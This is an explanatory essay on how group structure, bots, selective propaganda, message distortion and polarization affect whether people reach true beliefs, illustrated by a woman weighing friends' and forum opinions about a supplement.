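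Suppose nine of Ruth's friends have an opinion. If each has made up her own mind, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time. If all nine repeat the same article, they are right only as often as its author, 60 percent of the time. The majority is also right only 60 percent of the time if just five repeat the article, because five are enough to decide the majority. If the supplement's maker planted the article, the majority is wrong.

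The forum could also filter out bots. Suppose that people and bots have each written 100 posts. If a filter removes 90 percent of the bots' posts and, by mistake, 10 percent of the people's, 90 posts by people and 10 by bots remain. The right answer then has 54 of the 100 posts, and in a long thread with the same proportions, the majority is right again. But a filter that caught only 80 percent of the bots' posts would leave 54 right answers and 56 wrong ones.

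| Where Ruth asks | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Long thread, bots well under a sixth of posts | nearly always |
| Long thread, bots well over a sixth of posts | almost never |
| Nine friends who think independently | 73% |
| Nine friends who repeat one human source | 60% |
| Long thread, half bots before the filter | nearly always |

These results depend on each person having a 60 percent chance of being right. If the chance were 40 percent, perhaps because the false claim is more appealing, the nine friends would be right 27 percent of the time, and a long thread with no bots would almost always be wrong. The larger the group, the more likely its majority is to go the way its members lean. The bots do so much damage because they all push the same answer. If they split evenly between the two answers, the human majority would decide, however many bots there were.

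Following the majority is also a crude way to read a forum. If Ruth knew that bots wrote exactly half the posts and all backed one answer, she could work out the truth. That answer would get 70 percent of the posts if it were false (all the bots' posts and 40 percent of the people's) and 80 percent if it were true. But if bots might instead write two thirds of the posts, a false answer could get 80 percent too, and she could no longer tell whether it was true. She might do better to ignore the count and listen to Tom. If he is right 90 percent of the time, he alone is right more often than the nine friends together.

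### Why researchers can learn more by sharing less

In the voting example everyone's opinion is fixed, but real groups learn by trying things and sharing the results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagined four doctors who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Only the last two try it. The treatment is in fact better, but both doctors have bad luck with their patients. If all four hear both results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent, and none of them uses the treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. With the probabilities Zollman chose, this happens 16 percent of the time. If the most confident doctor had not heard about her colleague's failure, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56 percent, and she would have kept testing.

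Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, the old treatment works half the time, and the new one works very slightly more often. In each round, people use the treatment they think is better, see their own results and those of their contacts, and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule. In some groups the members formed a ring and each heard only from two neighbours, while in others everyone heard from everyone. The rings reached the truth more often, but the fully connected groups were much faster when they did reach it.

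In a ring, a run of bad luck with the better treatment stays local, so somebody nearby usually keeps testing it. In a fully connected group, the same bad luck discourages everyone at once. Zollman checked every possible network of up to six people and found that sparser ones were more reliable and that closure reduced reliability.

Ruth's chat, in which all twelve members hear everything the others report, therefore has the least reliable shape in the model. The result supports having fewer ties within a group, not closing the group off from outsiders. Zollman added that limiting information helps only if it doesn't split the network into separate pieces.

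Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the new treatment worked 50.1 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent. In groups of ten who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. Larger groups also reduced the ring's advantage. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the truth in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12 percent of runs, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

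The ring therefore has an advantage mainly when the group is small, each person has little data and the two options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that people should worry less about over-connected research communities. They also suggest better remedies, such as a few stubborn members who keep testing the unpopular option, or a rule about how much evidence a claim needs.

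A dozen friends trying a supplement on themselves fall within that difficult range. Blood pressure varies from day to day, each friend can test the supplement on only one person, and a bad week for two of them could decide the question for all twelve. The larger group on the forum would protect Ruth better than any rearrangement of the chat, as long as its members were real and reported honestly. Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, found similarly mixed results in two other models, where more contact can help people agree and find the truth but doesn't always.

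### A propagandist who tells no lies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds to Zollman's model a propagandist who wants the group to get the answer wrong. The propagandist is based on the American tobacco industry, which from 1954 promoted genuine research that happened to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Scientists test a new treatment as before, and policy makers, who collect no data themselves, listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist reads everything and passes on to the policy makers only the real results that make the better treatment look worse.

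In one of their settings, 20 scientists each treat ten patients a round with a treatment that works 55 percent of the time. Count each success as a point for the treatment and each failure as a point against. A scientist's results average 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, or +1. But about a quarter of the studies have more failures than successes by chance, and those average −3. The propagandist sends these studies, about five a round, to every policy maker, and together they add up to roughly −16. A policy maker who follows ten of the scientists receives +10 from them and −16 from the propagandist, and becomes surer of the wrong answer every round. One who follows all 20 receives +20 and −16, and slowly learns the truth.

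The scientists nearly always reach the right conclusion, while the policy makers can end up almost certain of the opposite. Adding more scientists doesn't help policy makers who still listen to only ten of them, because it gives the propagandist more unlucky results to choose from. Larger studies do help, since fewer of them give the wrong result by chance. A propagandist who pays for research therefore does best to run many tiny trials and publish the ones that fail. In one trial of 1,000 patients, there is less than one chance in a thousand that the treatment fails for most of them, but if they are split into 100 trials of ten, about 26 of those trials will have more failures than successes.

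When the results the propagandist selects outweigh the honest ones, each further round of debate among the scientists pushes the policy makers further from the truth, so the public does better if the scientists agree quickly. The slower ring network that Zollman found more reliable for researchers can therefore be worse for everyone who relies on their work.

For Ruth, the model means that excluding bots is not enough. The maker of the supplement could collect testimonials from real patients whose blood pressure happened to fall, and a friend could paste them into the chat in good faith. Ruth would then have only eleven other people's experience to weigh against the maker's selection, whereas a busy forum might have hundreds. If nobody pasted anything into the chat, it would be safe from the maker, but its members would have little evidence. An even-handed friend can do some harm too, because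 in another version of the model, policy makers take longer to accept the better treatment when a journalist reports one result from each side every round.

In Weatherall and colleagues' model, policy makers take every result at face value. A real person might notice that one source never brings good news and start to discount it. The policy makers may also hear the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist, but the pattern remained.

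### Limiting how far a message travels

A testimonial reaches Ruth intact if someone pastes it, but people often retell things in their own words. *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2022) mentions a tweet that invited people to watch a "street style shooting" for an advertisement at Oxford Circus in London. Within minutes, others were passing it on as a warning about gunfire.

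In Jackson and colleagues' model, a message is either true or false, and each person who hears it may reverse it. Suppose the truth is "the supplement is useless", each hearing has a 15 percent chance of turning this into "it works", and the opposite mistake never happens. After four hearings, the message is still right 52 percent of the time (0.85⁴), and after five, 44 percent. If everybody hears from three others, most messages come from far away in the network. In the example Jackson and colleagues give, the person at the end receives 58 true messages and 63 false ones.

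A platform can raise the share of true messages a person receives without knowing which ones are true. If it blocks messages from the furthest sources, she receives 22 true messages and 18 false ones. If it lets each person hear from only two others on average, she receives 19 true and 12 false. She hears much less in both cases, but most of the messages are now true.

The distance at which most messages become false depends on how lopsided the mistakes are. If *s* is the rate of the rarer mistake and *l* the rate of the commoner one, the limit is

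log(½ × (1 − *s*/*l*)) / log(1 − *s* − *l*)

With rates of 3 and 10 percent, the limit is about 7.5 hearings. If both mistakes are equally common, there is no limit, because the errors cancel out and even distant messages lean slightly towards the truth. Jackson and colleagues proved in an earlier version of the work, *Learning through the Grapevine* (2018), that a little uncertainty about which mistake is more common makes very distant messages worthless, however many arrive. Ruth had the same problem when she wasn't sure how many of the forum's posts came from bots.

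Limiting how far a message can travel works better than limiting how many people a user can forward it to, but it requires the platform to track each message. WhatsApp, which can't read its users' messages, instead limited forwarding to five recipients at a time.

Both caps let people keep all their contacts, whereas retreating to a closed trust network removes some, possibly those closest to the source. Tom could hear of the recall from the manufacturer and tell Ruth. Without him, the news might reach her through a newspaper, then a friend's cousin, then a friend. The chat shortens the chain only when friends report what happened to them. Jackson and colleagues also point out that people who know one another may distort messages in the same direction. In that case, looser limits could help by letting in people who distort messages in the opposite direction.

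Retelling a claim can do damage even when the claim itself survives. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), people listened to economic forecasts and passed them on in voice messages. They tended to pass on the forecasts but leave out the information about how reliable they were. In the same way, "My cousin thinks it might help, but she'd just changed her diet" can be retold as "it helps".

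### When discussion improves a group's guesses

Experiments can test whether real people behave at all like those in the models. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Joshua Becker's 2018 doctoral thesis, includes an experiment run with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of gumballs in a jar, saw other people's answers, and revised their own. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers. More than 1,300 people took part, in networks of 40, according to Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without 'Opinion Leaders'* (2017).

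The average guess became more accurate in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, even though people's answers also became more alike. In networks where one person was connected to everyone else, the average was as likely to get worse as to get better.

According to Becker and colleagues, accuracy improves because people with better guesses tend to change them less. Suppose a jar holds 100 gumballs and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, an average of 130. If each moves halfway towards the mean of the other two, the average stays at 130. If the first person is surer of herself and moves only a fifth of the way, the guesses become 109, 130 and 137.5, and the average falls to 125.5. But if the first two can see only the guess of 160, and everyone moves halfway, the average rises to 137.5.

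This is why Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses the same model to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether discussion helps. A reanalysis of data from 2,885 people, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that the effect depends on the pattern of people's first guesses as well as on how centralized the network is.

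The result is encouraging for closed groups of equals. Ruth's friends all hear one another, so discussing a numerical question, such as how much salt is safe, might well improve their answer. A chat that gets all its medical news from one member is more like the networks with a central person, and would do only as well as that member.

The evidence is weaker for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the supplement works. Becker writes that on these questions, confident people seem to be more accurate only when the majority is already right. If most of the friends are wrong, the confident ones are probably wrong too, and talking could entrench the mistake. Becker found no experiment that had tested this.

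### The same experiment among partisans

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, by Becker, Centola and the political scientist Ethan Porter, reports that discussion improved people's factual beliefs even in groups made up entirely of one party's supporters. The two parties' beliefs also moved closer together, although supporters of one party never talked to supporters of the other, according to The Living Library's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*.

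The two sides can move closer together just by each moving closer to the truth. Suppose the true figure is 5, and one party's supporters guess 3 on average while the other's guess 9. If discussion halves each group's error, the averages become 4 and 7, and the gap shrinks from 6 to 3.

This is the best experimental evidence that isolation need not make groups less accurate or drive them apart. But the participants had a reason to be accurate. In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker cautions that a group out to stir up controversy might behave differently. The groups also exchanged estimates of facts, whereas real partisans exchange jokes, grievances and links chosen to make the other side look bad. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model could easily mislead a group like that.

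Closed groups can also choose their members badly. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) found that people sought help with a non-political task from others who shared their politics, even when someone else was better at it. If Ruth vouches for newcomers in the same way, she will pass over some of the people most able to correct her.

Mixed groups seem to do better on tasks that involve argument. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically diverse teams of editors produced better articles than teams of moderates or teams that shared one political leaning. The study is observational, and editors who choose to work with their political opponents may be unusually patient. Wikipedia also has rules about sources that few chats have.

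### Whether isolation or contact drives groups apart

Models of polarization disagree about closed groups mainly because they make different assumptions about how people respond to disagreement. If people shift their views towards those who disagree with them, isolation removes an influence that keeps groups' views close, but if they shift away, isolation can limit polarization.

Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, explains how the isolation could arise. His simulation borrows from Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which neighbourhoods divide even though nobody insists on living only among people like themselves. Once a community becomes slightly unbalanced, some people leave and regroup, which unbalances other communities.

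Suppose, with invented numbers, that people stay in a group as long as at least 40 percent of its members, including themselves, share their view. A group split six to four is stable. If one of the four leaves because she is tired of bots, the other three are only a third of the remaining nine, so they leave too. All four then join another group where six of the ten members already share their view. The other four members of that group are now only 29 percent of it, so they leave as well. Both groups end up uniform, although everyone was willing to be in a 40 percent minority.

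Bots could therefore sort people by opinion even if no one wants to avoid opponents. But Törnberg's result is about who ends up grouped together, and the partisan experiment found that a like-minded group does not necessarily become more extreme.

In other models, people grow apart even though they are in full contact. Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017) introduces a model in which people share real evidence and try to find the truth, but trust evidence less when it comes from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. Two camps can form and stop learning from each other. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) notes that this can happen whatever the shape of the network. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to several questions at once, in a group where everybody sees everybody's evidence, to examine how opinions on unrelated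 subjects can come to line up. In this model, a patient who distrusts someone about vaccines would also ignore what that person says about her tablets.

On this account, adding ties between the camps does little, and so does cutting them. What matters is whether people believe one another.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, attribute polarization more directly to contact. Their simulated people care only about accuracy but have little information for judging their sources. Communicating through a network polarizes them, as does a common way of estimating how reliable sources are, and the two effects reinforce each other. The effect grows with the size of the network, which would be a reason to prefer small groups.

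The most specific argument against contact with the other side concerns dislike. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* models people who want to match their own side and differ from the other. If the two sides are equal in size and the wish to match is stronger, everyone comes to agree when people see a fair sample of the population, but the sides can polarize when people see mostly the other side. If the wish to match is twice as strong as the wish to differ, for example, the model implies that the sides will agree as long as more than a third of what each person sees comes from their own side.

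A feed that favours outrage could push people below that limit by showing them their opponents all day, and a closed chat would take them back above it. This would fit the small fall in dislike of the other party among Americans who left Facebook, though that fall may have been chance. It wouldn't fit the result from Bosnia, where leaving Facebook made people colder towards other ethnic groups, so neither kind of model can be right everywhere.

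Closed groups that drift apart may be hard to reunite. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) simulates different ways of recommending contacts and finds that clusters that are already both separate and polarized become steadily harder to escape. But the paper also cites studies in which public issues rise and fade in cycles, and its own simulated people can reach agreement when they influence one another strongly enough. An argument about a supplement may end when the product disappears, but the split over vaccines is more likely to last because Ruth's friends would bring it with them to the next question.
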